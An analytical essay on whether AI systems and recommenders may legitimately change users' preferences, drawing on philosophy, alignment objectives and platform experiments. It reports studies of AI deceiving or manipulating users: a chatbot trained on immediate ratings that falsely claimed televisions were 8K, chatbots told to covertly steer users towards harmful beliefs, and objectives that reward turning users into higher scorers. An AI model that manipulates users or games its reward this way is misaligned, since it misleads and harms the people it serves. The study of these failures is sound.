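These replies work well against overruling people but less well against offering them more options, since a preference that someone formed when she had few options is weak evidence of what she would want if she had more. An outsider can offer her more options without deciding that she is deluded. A company that could dismiss its users' wishes as adaptive would have an excuse to ignore any complaint. It would do better to improve their options and see whether their preferences persist.

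### Proposals made for AI

Franklin and colleagues build their proposal on preference-change preferences, people's wishes about how their own tastes may change. They argue that people have strong reason to want methods that aren't manipulative, are chosen with their interests in mind and help them towards their own goals. Ashton and Franklin turn this into a procedure in which a system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone would ask her first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. They also want systems to help people who wish to change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a recommender that learned only the dislike could leave him stuck with it.

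The procedure works only for changes that a system can predict. Researchers have struggled to detect lasting changes in preference even in trials with thousands of people, so few companies could honestly tell a user how a year of recommendations will change what she wants.

In her essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann requires AI systems neither to cause illegitimate changes of value nor to prevent legitimate ones. She considers a change illegitimate to the extent that something impedes the person's ability to determine it herself and to correct its course. This improves on Christman's test in one respect, because it concerns what the woman can do while her tastes are changing, when she may still want to turn back, and not only what she would think of the process in retrospect. But self-determination comes in degrees. A man who lets a friend choose all his music isn't directing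 his tastes much either, and Ammann's criterion sets no minimum for how much direction is enough.

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, counts a shift in values as a distortion only if the user connects his regret or discomfort to the AI's influence. Its classification instructions treat "I've decided" as a sign of legitimate development and "you convinced me" as a sign of distortion. These criteria avoid blaming the AI for every change in values, but they can't detect a user whose endorsement the AI has produced, because he will say "I've decided" too. They also treat "you convinced me" as a warning sign, although people say the same after hearing a good argument.

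Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a user's preferences can determine which changes of preference are legitimate. If someone's preferences change because she has learned something, an assistant can follow the better-informed ones. But people also drift, change themselves on purpose, or go through transformative experiences such as parenthood, and then the new preferences are no better informed than the old. They therefore suggest that an assistant should follow the norms of its role, meaning what people expect of a good assistant. Such an assistant wouldn't assume it knew what its user valued, and it would help her make hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It would let her values grow through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting her, and it would respect other people.

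Norms for assistants are easier to apply than a theory of the good life, because people already have views about how a good assistant behaves. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to allow only "normatively acceptable" ways for values to change, so they rely on a notion of legitimacy that they don't define. They think society will have to decide the norms collectively. That will be hardest for products with no settled role. A chatbot that presents itself as a girlfriend might be judged by the norms for assistants, friends, therapists or fictional characters, which differ a great deal.

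### The five conditions of Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in a mathematical sketch. They treat a person's preferences as part of the situation that a system changes, along with her beliefs and the outside world. The system tries to improve her well-being, which it can only estimate, and it must satisfy five conditions while doing so:

- Inner coherence limits how far the system may set her passing wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values against one another.
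- Reflective endorsement requires that at the end of the period she doesn't look back and wish it had gone differently.
- Bounded influence keeps her preferences within a set distance of where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
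- Empowerment under uncertainty means that the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The conditions compensate for one another's weaknesses. Reflective endorsement is circular by itself, because a person judges the change with the preferences she has after it, but bounded influence limits how far the system can move those preferences.

Bounded influence is the most precise of the five, but its formula needs fixing. Let Δ(t) be the distance in week t between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that each Δ(t) stay within a limit and that their sum stay within a total budget. Suppose an app raises a man's liking for jazz from 20 to 25 on a 100-point scale, and it stays at 25 when it would otherwise have stayed at 20. Each week adds 5 to the sum. With a budget of 100, the sum exceeds the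 budget in week 21, although his taste hasn't changed since the first week. Over a long enough period, the formula therefore rules out any lasting change, however small and welcome, unless the budget also grows. Counting only each week's new change would fit the purpose better.

Kanwal and Tran say their conditions are one possible set, and they leave the limits, measures and baseline open. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is the wrong guide when someone's existing preferences involve serious harm, as in addiction. No one has shown that a system could estimate these quantities for a real person, so for now the sketch is more useful as a checklist than as something engineers could run.

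### Three cases

Three invented cases show where the tests disagree:

- A music app plays a man more and more jazz because similar listeners enjoyed it. Six months later he goes to jazz clubs without any prompting.
- A man who has just moved to a new city talks to a companion chatbot every evening. A year later his colleagues invite him out, and he finds that he prefers the chatbot. He says he is content.
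- A woman who used to follow politics closely reads a news feed that shows her a little less of it each month, because she lingers on other stories. After two years she has stopped caring, and she hasn't noticed the change.

| Test | Jazz listener | Lonely chatbot user | Reader who loses interest in politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction only | Fine. He wants jazz and gets it. | Fine, since the chatbot is always available. | Fine. She gets the stories she now wants. |
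| A better life | Fine, and perhaps a small gain. | Bad, if friendship is part of a good life. | Bad, if taking part in public life is. |
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Passes. He is glad of it. | Passes, unless he wishes he wanted human company. | Passes now. She would have rejected it two years ago. |
| History (Christman) | Probably passes. | May fail if he learns that training rewarded long conversations. | Uncertain. She may no longer care enough to object. |
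| Adapted preferences (Elster, Nussbaum) | No concern. He had other music all along. | Carries less authority, because he formed it when he had no friends nearby. | Some concern, though she could have found political news elsewhere. |
| Preference-change preferences | Passes if he is happy for software to lead him to new tastes. | Depends on whether he wanted a stopgap or a substitute. | Fails if she wanted to stay informed or to be asked first. |
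| Self-determination (Ammann) | Mostly passes. The app began it, but he took it further himself. | Fails to the extent that the chatbot makes it hard to cut back. | Fails. She couldn't correct a change she hadn't noticed. |
| Norms of the role | Fine for a music guide. | Fails for an assistant, which should help him meet people. Unclear for a companion. | Fails for a newspaper editor. Unclear for an entertainment app. |
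| Constructive Alignment | Passes if the limits allow for it. | May fail on coherence, if he still values friendship, and on keeping options open. | Each month may pass while the total exceeds the budget. |

The jazz listener's change of preference passes nearly every test. The lonely man's case is harder, and much depends on facts that the company could find out, such as what he hoped for when he signed up and whether the chatbot pleads with him when he tries to leave. If he wanted a substitute for friends, knows how the chatbot works and can stop using it whenever he likes, the remaining objection is that his life would be better with friends in it. That may be true, and his sister could reasonably tell him so, but it is a weak reason for the company to decide for him.

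Nobody pressured or deceived the woman who lost interest in politics, and she has no complaint. Her change of preference most clearly fails the tests that ask whether she could have noticed and corrected it at the time. This supports Ammann's criterion, because a slow change can remove the concern that would have led someone to object to it. Asking her afterwards is too late, so to treat her fairly, a feed would have to show her how her reading was changing while she still cared about politics.

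### Power over what millions want

Suppose the news company told its readers how the feed was changing their interests, let them turn this off, and found that those who lost interest in politics were calmer and glad of the change. If it has 50 million readers and 2% of them stop following politics, that is a million people. Perhaps none of them has been wronged, but one company has still altered the electorate. Next year it could do the same in a single region, or make people more interested in politics instead.

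Moritz Hardt and colleagues use the term performative power for a firm's ability to cause change in the population that uses its system. Ammann explains that a firm with little of this power can only predict what people will do, while a firm with a lot of it can steer them towards whatever is profitable. She expects such steering to make people's values simpler and more alike, because predictable customers are worth more. A commenter on her essay disagrees, because most recommenders only pick the item someone is most likely to engage with right now, and clickbait may make people less predictable later. The concern about power holds either way, since a firm that made its users' tastes more varied would also be steering them.

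Small effects can matter when they reach many people. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users and shifted the emotions those users expressed. The effect on each person was tiny, and an individual user would have had little to complain about except that the researchers hadn't asked permission.

Republican political philosophers, such as Philip Pettit, have a reason to object even if the firm is benevolent. They hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Readers whose interests depend on one company's ranking are in a similar but much milder position. Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* includes chapters on domination and political legitimacy, which treat online influence as a question about power as well as individual minds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues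 similarly think that any plan for a single AI system to optimise everyone's preferences would more likely end in a "tyranny of creator values".

Schools, churches and broadcasters have shaped what millions of people want for generations, so influence on this scale can't be illegitimate in itself. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis distinguished teachers in older traditions, who he thought were bound by the same values they passed on, from the "conditioners" he feared, who would stand outside those values and choose which ones to produce. Parents can also read a school's curriculum and vote against the people who set it, while the readers of a feed can usually do neither. They can leave, but that doesn't protect them from the feed's effects on their fellow voters.

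Even a well-intentioned company that adopted Kanwal and Tran's conditions in full would have to pick a baseline and a budget, and so decide how far the wants of millions of people may move and from what starting point. Those people have a claim to a say in that decision, however harmless each change would be.

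## Should a system serve the earlier self or the later one?

Giving people a say doesn't settle what a system should do when the same person asks for different things at different times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant must now go against one of her instructions.

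### A change of mind, a lapse and an induced change

The right response depends on why Alice placed the order. She may have changed her mind after months of salad and decided to enjoy her food and accept the risk. She may be having a lapse because she is tired and hungry tonight, though she still prefers to eat well. Or the assistant may have caused the change in what she wants. In a second version of the story, Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than urging her to eat well, so the assistant goes along with her bad habits. She ends up truly satisfied, although the Alice who gave the first instruction might have been horrified.

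Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, uses two examples to distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. Bill, a lifelong atheist who has valued facing death without religion, panics on his deathbed and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, visits the Vatican for the art and finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. After a car crash on the way home, she asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill is only tempted and still has his old values, while Brenda's values have changed. Economists often treat temptation as a brief change of preference, but he objects that this leaves out the conflict tempted people feel.

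Timing alone can lead people to abandon a plan. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people planned to wait for the better of two rewards while both were far off, then switched to the earlier one as it got close.

The assistant can see Alice's order but can't tell whether she is torn about it. It can ask her again at breakfast, when a craving should have passed. But if the assistant has changed what she wants, the change will last, so waiting won't reveal it. To detect it, somebody would have to examine what the assistant has been telling her for the past few months.

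### Past wishes and future ones

Pettigrew quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who recalled that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire "was not conditional on its own persistence". He wanted to be a poet later even if he no longer cared about it. Most desires are conditional in this way. Someone who orders soup for tomorrow's lunch, for example, usually wants it only if she will still feel like soup. Alice's instruction resembles Parfit's desire because she gave it for occasions when she would want something else.

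Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees. His example is Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and then, two weeks ago, came to care far more about particle physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and without their work she would have no university place. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give their wishes some weight, just as a student might consider the hopes of a grandmother who made sacrifices for her. The argument applies to Alice to the extent that she is healthier tonight because her earlier selves ate dull dinners for months.

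*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) also questions whether a person's earlier and later selves are fully one person. It starts from the common belief that any future person must be either us or someone else. According to Pettigrew, Parfit argued that whether two selves are the same person often matters less in ethics than how far they share memories, beliefs and experiences, which is a matter of degree. Alice tonight may share many of these with herself next week but few with herself in forty years.

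The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values, as becoming a parent often does. Someone deciding whether to have a child has to rely on values that parenthood may change. They could consult statistics on how other parents came to feel, but Paul worries that they would then be deferring to strangers and alienated from their own choice. A similar worry applies to an assistant that uses the records of people like Alice to predict what she will come to want.

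### Pettigrew's rule

Pettigrew suggests that someone facing such a decision should think of herself as a collective of selves with different values. She first lists the possible outcomes of each option. For each outcome, she takes a weighted average of the values that all her past, present and future selves give it, then multiplies that average by the probability she now gives the outcome. She adds up the results for each option and picks the one with the highest total.

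Suppose each option has one certain outcome, so that probabilities drop out, and three selves score the options from 0 to 10.

| | Alice in January, who gave the instruction | Alice tonight | Alice next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant orders the food | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| The assistant refuses | 8 | 2 | 6 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, ordering scores 4.9 and refusing 4.4. Moving just 0.1 of the weight from tonight's Alice to January's reverses the advice, because ordering then scores 4.1 and refusing 5.0.

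Whether tonight's order is a lapse can matter even more. If it is, her real values tonight might be 2 for ordering and 7 for refusing. Refusing then scores 6.9 and ordering 1.9, even with the original weights.

Pettigrew finds few rules of rationality that fix the weights. He instead offers considerations, such as giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values. This offers some protection against induced change. Suppose soothing Alice's worries is worth 1 to her now and 10 to the contented person she would become, while encouraging her to eat well is worth 8 now and 6 later. Soothing scores higher only if the later self gets more than about 64% of the weight, which she probably won't if her values have moved far from Alice's present ones. But the same consideration also counts against welcome changes, since a man in despair would give little weight to the self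 he would be after recovering.

The rule also requires a common scale for different selves' scores, and its advice can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man assigns a value of 2 to adopting a girl called Sophie and 1 to not adopting her, both now and later. When he divides the outcomes by whether she turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, the value of adopting falls to 0, and the advice reverses. Pettigrew would describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about, but an assistant could hardly know all of that about Alice.

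Even a correct calculation wouldn't show that an assistant may impose the result. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, says that philosophers had discussed at length what changing values mean for rational choice but had hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. Under his rule, the present self sets the weights, so an assistant acting for Alice would first have to decide whether the present self is Alice in January or Alice tonight.

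### Advance commitments

One way to give the earlier self authority is to let it bind the later one. Pettigrew retells Parfit's case of a young Russian count, Pyotr, who is a socialist and will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it, even if he later asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. People can usually release others from promises made to them, but Parfit thinks Anna should refuse because the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the man she made the promise to.

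Alice's assistant is in a similar position to Anna, but other people have less at stake. The peasants would lose their land if Anna gave in, while Alice's dinner mainly affects Alice. Treating the later Alice as a different person with no authority over what she eats would be excessive. The assistant could follow her earlier instruction but let her cancel it with a day's notice, which is longer than most cravings last and still allows for a real change of mind. She could ring the restaurant herself in the meantime. Ideally, she would have chosen the notice period in January. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, changes to the limits likewise took effect the next day.

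A commitment that nobody can cancel is harder to defend. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can sign up now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows he will later want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign. He gives the older Fernando less weight the further his values are from the younger man's. This stops an extreme later self from dominating the decision, but it also means that the more strongly the older Fernando objects, the less his objection counts.

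### Eight objectives for a machine

A company that trains a system has to settle these questions when it chooses the system's objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in a model where the way a person scores the system's actions can change, including through the system's influence. These scores reflect the person's moods and beliefs as well as her preferences. Each objective is a way to judge the system's policy, which is its rule for what to do in each situation.

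| Objective | What the system maximises | Intuition | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of the scores she gives each moment as she lives it | The person living through a moment should judge it | It can pay to turn her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The score her last self gives the whole period | People judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so almost any influence is open |
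| Initial reward | The score her first self would give the whole period | A system that ignores changes in her has no reason to cause them | It can lock in old wishes, make her miserable and still change her |
| Natural-shifts reward | The scores of the selves she would probably have become without the system | She should be free to grow in her own way | It gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still push her off course |
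| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her development as it would have been | This rules out influence directly | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her present self's score for the next step alone | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change her | Some influence pays at once, such as clickbait, and the system is less capable |
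| Privileged reward | The score of one chosen self or ideal standard | If one judgement is right, use it | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Nothing single. Every possible self must rate the policy at least as good as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and as good for the rest | No self ends up worse off | Often only inaction qualifies |

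Some of these objectives resemble existing practice. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period, and final reward to the usual training of chat assistants, in which people rate an answer after reading it. The match is loose, and chat assistant training also resembles myopic reward because it scores one answer at a time.

An influence isn't justified just because the person is glad of it afterwards, though that seems a natural justification and makes final reward tempting. One of Pettigrew's examples shows why. A man is choosing between a bleak novel and a frothy one that he currently likes equally. Whichever he reads, he will end up preferring it to the other. But the bleak one will leave him low and the frothy one will lift his spirits, so he should read the frothy one, even though he would be glad of either choice.

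### The poet and the problem of lock-in

Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's memory of wanting to be a poet to show what can happen when a system serves only a person's initial wish. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score every step of that life at −10. An assistant that maximises his initial reward will still make him a poet and keep him one. It would do the same however low the later score was, so there is no limit to how badly the later Derek might fare.

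Natural-shifts reward leads to the same advice, because without the assistant, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet. Under final reward, the best-scoring policy keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he admires poetry again when he judges the whole period.

Derek never asked to be happy, and plenty of people choose a hard life for the sake of their work. That justifies the assistant helping him to start, but it is a poor reason to keep pushing him after he has found out what the life is like and wants to leave it.

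Serving the initial wish can also prevent someone from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, initially approves of. If he approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months might not help, because the chatbot may have kept him from changing his mind.

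They also imagine a cooking video game in which a robot helps a human player who comes to enjoy whichever job he does. At first, he cares only about serving soup. Under initial reward, the robot would stop him from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding it would raise the team's score, because he might start to like it. Under real-time reward, the robot would instead block the plates he needs for serving until he started adding onions. Each soup takes three onions, so he would get more enjoyment from adding them than from serving.

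### When every self has a veto

ParetoUD protects people like Derek, because the self who hates being a poet would object. The case of Diana shows a drawback of this protection. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Exercise makes her energetic, and she then scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Once energetic, she also thinks the trainer should nudge her when she is tired.

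Over three steps, constant nudging is worth 300 to energetic Diana and −300 to tired Diana, who would get 30 from being left alone. Each nudge leaves tired Diana 110 worse off than inaction would, so ParetoUD rejects any policy with even one nudge and leaves her on the couch.

The objective sometimes allows the system to act. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's undecided self, future cook self and future teacher self all think that staying undecided would be the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career, but the objective doesn't determine which one.

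Unanimity is hard to get partly because the test includes every self that some policy could produce. If a system could turn Alice into someone who despises healthy food, that possible Alice can veto the recipes it offers her today, even though nobody wants Alice to become that person. A more persuasive system would therefore face a stricter test, because it could produce more kinds of people.

### What counts as doing nothing

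ParetoUD, natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward all depend on an inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. This baseline is fairly clear for a trainer that can stay silent, but less clear for a feed, which has to show something. The company could count showing posts in chronological order, the most popular posts or a random selection as doing nothing, or it could compare its users with people who don't have the app.

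The choice of baseline can change whether a system appears to have raised or lowered a person's interest in something. Suppose that after a year with a ranked feed, a woman's interest in politics is 40 on a 100-point scale. The ranked feed lowered her interest by 10 points compared with a chronological feed, which would have left it at 50. It raised her interest by 10 compared with a feed of the most popular posts, which would have left it at 30, and lowered it by 20 compared with not using the app, which would have left it at 60. In an example about a system that can show people clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranks posts by votes would probably show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary and recommend more caution about influence where inaction is hard to define.

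The baseline's starting date matters too. If the company asks each morning what would happen if the feed stopped influencing her that day, it treats everything the feed has already done to her as her natural condition. A baseline that starts when she joined avoids this, but after five years nobody can say with confidence what she would have been like without the feed. The company could estimate the feed's average effect by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on a plain feed, but not its effect on her.

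The baseline may also be bad for people, as it is in cases of addiction. Without the assistant, Alice might have gone on eating badly until she was seriously ill.

### An impossibility or a trade-off

Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples to show that each of the eight objectives can go wrong or become too cautious. They don't show how often that would happen with real people, or prove that every possible objective must fail.

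The paper's more general argument compares Diana's case with a mathematically identical one, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is then glad of it. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, while many would want the trainer to nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so if those judgments are right, it gets one of them wrong.

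This impossibility is narrow because it depends on a model that, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, can't directly express meta-preferences. If Diana had asked for nudges on a day when she felt well, and Bob had asked never to see conspiracy theories, a system that knew this could treat them differently. But it is hard to find out people's meta-preferences and to make sure the system hasn't already influenced them.

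A designer can either limit a system to actions that every self would accept, and lose much of the good it could do, or judge which influences are acceptable and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) avoid choosing between versions of a person by limiting how a system may affect the course of her preferences. Their distinction between passing wants and deeper values works well for a lapse. Alice tonight has both a craving and a commitment to her health, so the assistant faces a conflict within one self. The distinction helps less with someone like Brenda, whose deepest values have changed.

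Designers should be more cautious when a system's mistakes are harder for the user to correct. If Alice's assistant wrongly takes a change of mind for a lapse, she goes without a burger for a day and can correct it the next morning. The reader who slowly lost interest in politics had no wish to complain, so the designers of a feed like hers have much more reason to be cautious.

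## Which design rules follow, and do they work?

Caution helps a designer only if it is stated as a rule that engineers can build and outsiders can check. The table matches seven such rules to the positions that support them. These matches are inferences, since few of the philosophers were writing about software.

| Positions in favour | Design rule | Test of compliance | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
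| Endorsement on reflection; a better life; the Kantian objection to using people | 1. Don't train on a signal that the system can raise by changing the user. | Compare the training score with users' judgements once they know how things turned out. | Several |
| Preferences should develop as they would have without the system; limits on a firm's power over millions | 2. Estimate shifts away from a baseline and penalise them. | Offer the same menu to users and to a comparison group, and compare their choices. | Two |
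| Christman's history test; self-determination; manipulation as hidden influence | 3. Disclose the influence and its aim. | Ask a sample of users what the system is meant to get them to do. | Several |
| Nearly all, including the view that only satisfaction counts | 4. Make leaving as easy as joining. | Time both, and count the people who give up. | Nearly all |
| Preference-change preferences; endorsement; self-determination | 5. Ask users how they want to be changed, and give them controls. | Check that random users can find the controls and that using them changes what they see. | Several |
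| Self-determination; a better life; the norms of a good assistant | 6. Build competence where the user wants it, and advise directly where she doesn't. | Withdraw the help and test the people who asked to learn. | Several |
| The duty to protect people whose interests depend on one's choices | 7. Monitor harm to the most susceptible users. | Report results for the worst-affected 1% as well as the average. | One |

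The last rule has the narrowest support because someone who judges outcomes only by total well-being could accept a large loss for a few people in return for a small gain for many.

### Training on later judgements

Companies break the first rule when they train a chat assistant on ratings people give at the end of a conversation, because the assistant can raise its rating by making them too hopeful. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot knew the details of three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a feature she needed scored −1. Otherwise, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, a shopper who needed an 8K television and paid £1,000 for one when the cheapest suitable one cost £800 would score 0.8.

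When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the shoppers' real scores fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K screens when none did. When the researchers instead showed the evaluator a simulation of how the purchase turned out before asking for a rating, satisfaction and real scores rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions was 8K. The simulation can help even if it contains errors, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome of a purchase by describing the purchase well.

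The experiment used small language models, and a larger one played both shopper and evaluator, though a study with human participants also favoured the delayed ratings. A more basic limit is that the shopper's needs never changed. Delayed ratings reveal false beliefs, but a chatbot that got people to love a worse television would still be rated well. To detect that, a company would have to judge the result by what users had wanted beforehand, which gives their earlier preferences priority over their later ones.

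Social media companies already use some signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that included people from seven major platforms. Five of the platforms surveyed users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. At one platform, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

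People use a platform less when it stops ranking posts by engagement altogether. When researchers moved Facebook and Instagram users to largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Adding measures of quality to an engagement ranking seems to reduce use much less, and may even increase it over time. After YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group of users. A month later they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active overall.

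Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, so a company could easily reject a change that would have paid off within months. These results are good for the company's revenue, but they don't show that users were better off.

### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

The second rule tackles changes in preference directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) set out the idea of a "safe policy", a way of recommending that designers trust not to change people badly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed it into a method with six steps:

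1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they picked.
2. Train a model to infer people's preferences from these records and predict how they will change. Nobody can observe preferences, so designers have to assume how preferences lead to choices.
3. Simulate the new recommender. The model predicts what a person would pick, adds the pick to her history, updates her preferences and repeats.
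4. Choose some changes to treat as safe. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines: the person's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop with a random feed, which they call natural.
5. Work out how much less she would value the items she picked if she had the baseline preferences.
6. Train the recommender on the sum of three scores, which value its recommendations by the preferences it produces, by her initial preferences and by her natural ones.

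Suppose a woman's liking for cooking programmes was 4 when she joined a feed. With a random feed it would now be 5, but this feed has raised it to 8. Her liking for documentaries is 6 by all three measures. A recommender trained on engagement alone shows her a cooking programme, because 8 is higher than 6. With the penalty, the recommender adds the three measures together. The cooking programme scores 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 and the documentary scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, so she gets the documentary.

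Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users.

| Recommender | Value by the preferences it produced | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| The same, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Trained only for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| The same, with the penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

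The recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed its simulated users towards a narrow range of tastes, and they engaged heavily with items they would once have found worthless. The penalty prevented this, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss "slight", which is hard to accept for a fall of that size. The loss was 14% when they trained both recommenders on the learned model of users instead of on the simulated users themselves.

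That learned model also overrated the unpenalised recommender, scoring it 7.17 in total across the three measures when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised version higher, so a company could use such a model to choose between two systems, but shouldn't rely on it to estimate how much harm either would do.

The simulation made some tastes easier to predict than others, which gave the recommender an incentive to push people towards those tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that tastes may not differ in this way in real settings, and that real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world.

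The results also depend heavily on the baseline. A random feed isn't neutral, because the simulated users adapt to what they expect to see. If a third of a catalogue were celebrity gossip, some of them might "naturally" acquire a taste for it. The method would then treat that taste as safe and could penalise a feed that kept them from developing it. Ashton and Franklin add that the penalty ignores whether the person welcomes the change. It would hinder someone who joined a music app to broaden her taste.

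Outsiders could check compliance without inferring anyone's preferences by comparing the choices people make in a fixed situation, as Kanwal and Tran suggest. For example, an auditor might offer the same twenty programmes to users of a new feed and to a comparison group. This measures behaviour, so the auditor would have to withdraw the feed and repeat the test to learn whether preferences had changed.

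### Removing the reason to change people

A gentler version of the second rule lets people's preferences change but removes the system's incentive to change them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply this to what they call delicate states, such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to harm deliberately and for which a good outcome is hard to specify. During training, designers score each action as if the delicate state had followed a baseline, regardless of how the action would really have affected it.

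Their illustration is a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the robot takes the short way. The method removes the robot's incentive to push the person but gives it no reason to help if they fall in.

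In a simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences a little. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition they call stability and consider hard to prove. The method would remove a recommender's incentive to change people's tastes to keep them scrolling, but it wouldn't protect them from a feed that changed their tastes by accident. Carroll's penalty also covers accidental changes, but it reduces engagement more.

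### Disclosing the influence and its aim

People may know that a feed is designed to take up their time but not know how it does so. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) therefore treats secrecy about the aim and secrecy about the means as separate objections. Under the third rule, companies should disclose both the aim and the means.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested such a disclosure on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had told the chatbot to push each person towards a harmful belief without admitting it. For example, it might steer someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted them after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also put a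 tag under each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while those with DISARM moved 3.3 points. This difference of 0.50 standard deviations is slightly larger than the effects of 0.35 to 0.43 that Smith and colleagues cite from a review of earlier research on warning people about persuasion or preparing them for it. DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, but about 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and under 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

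Warnings would be less useful if they also made people reject good advice. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, evidence still persuaded people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. This is some reason to hope that disclosure weakens manipulation more than it weakens good arguments. But Smith and colleagues didn't test an honest chatbot, so we can't tell from their experiment whether DISARM would have made people distrust one. They also measured beliefs straight after the conversation, which doesn't show whether the effects last.

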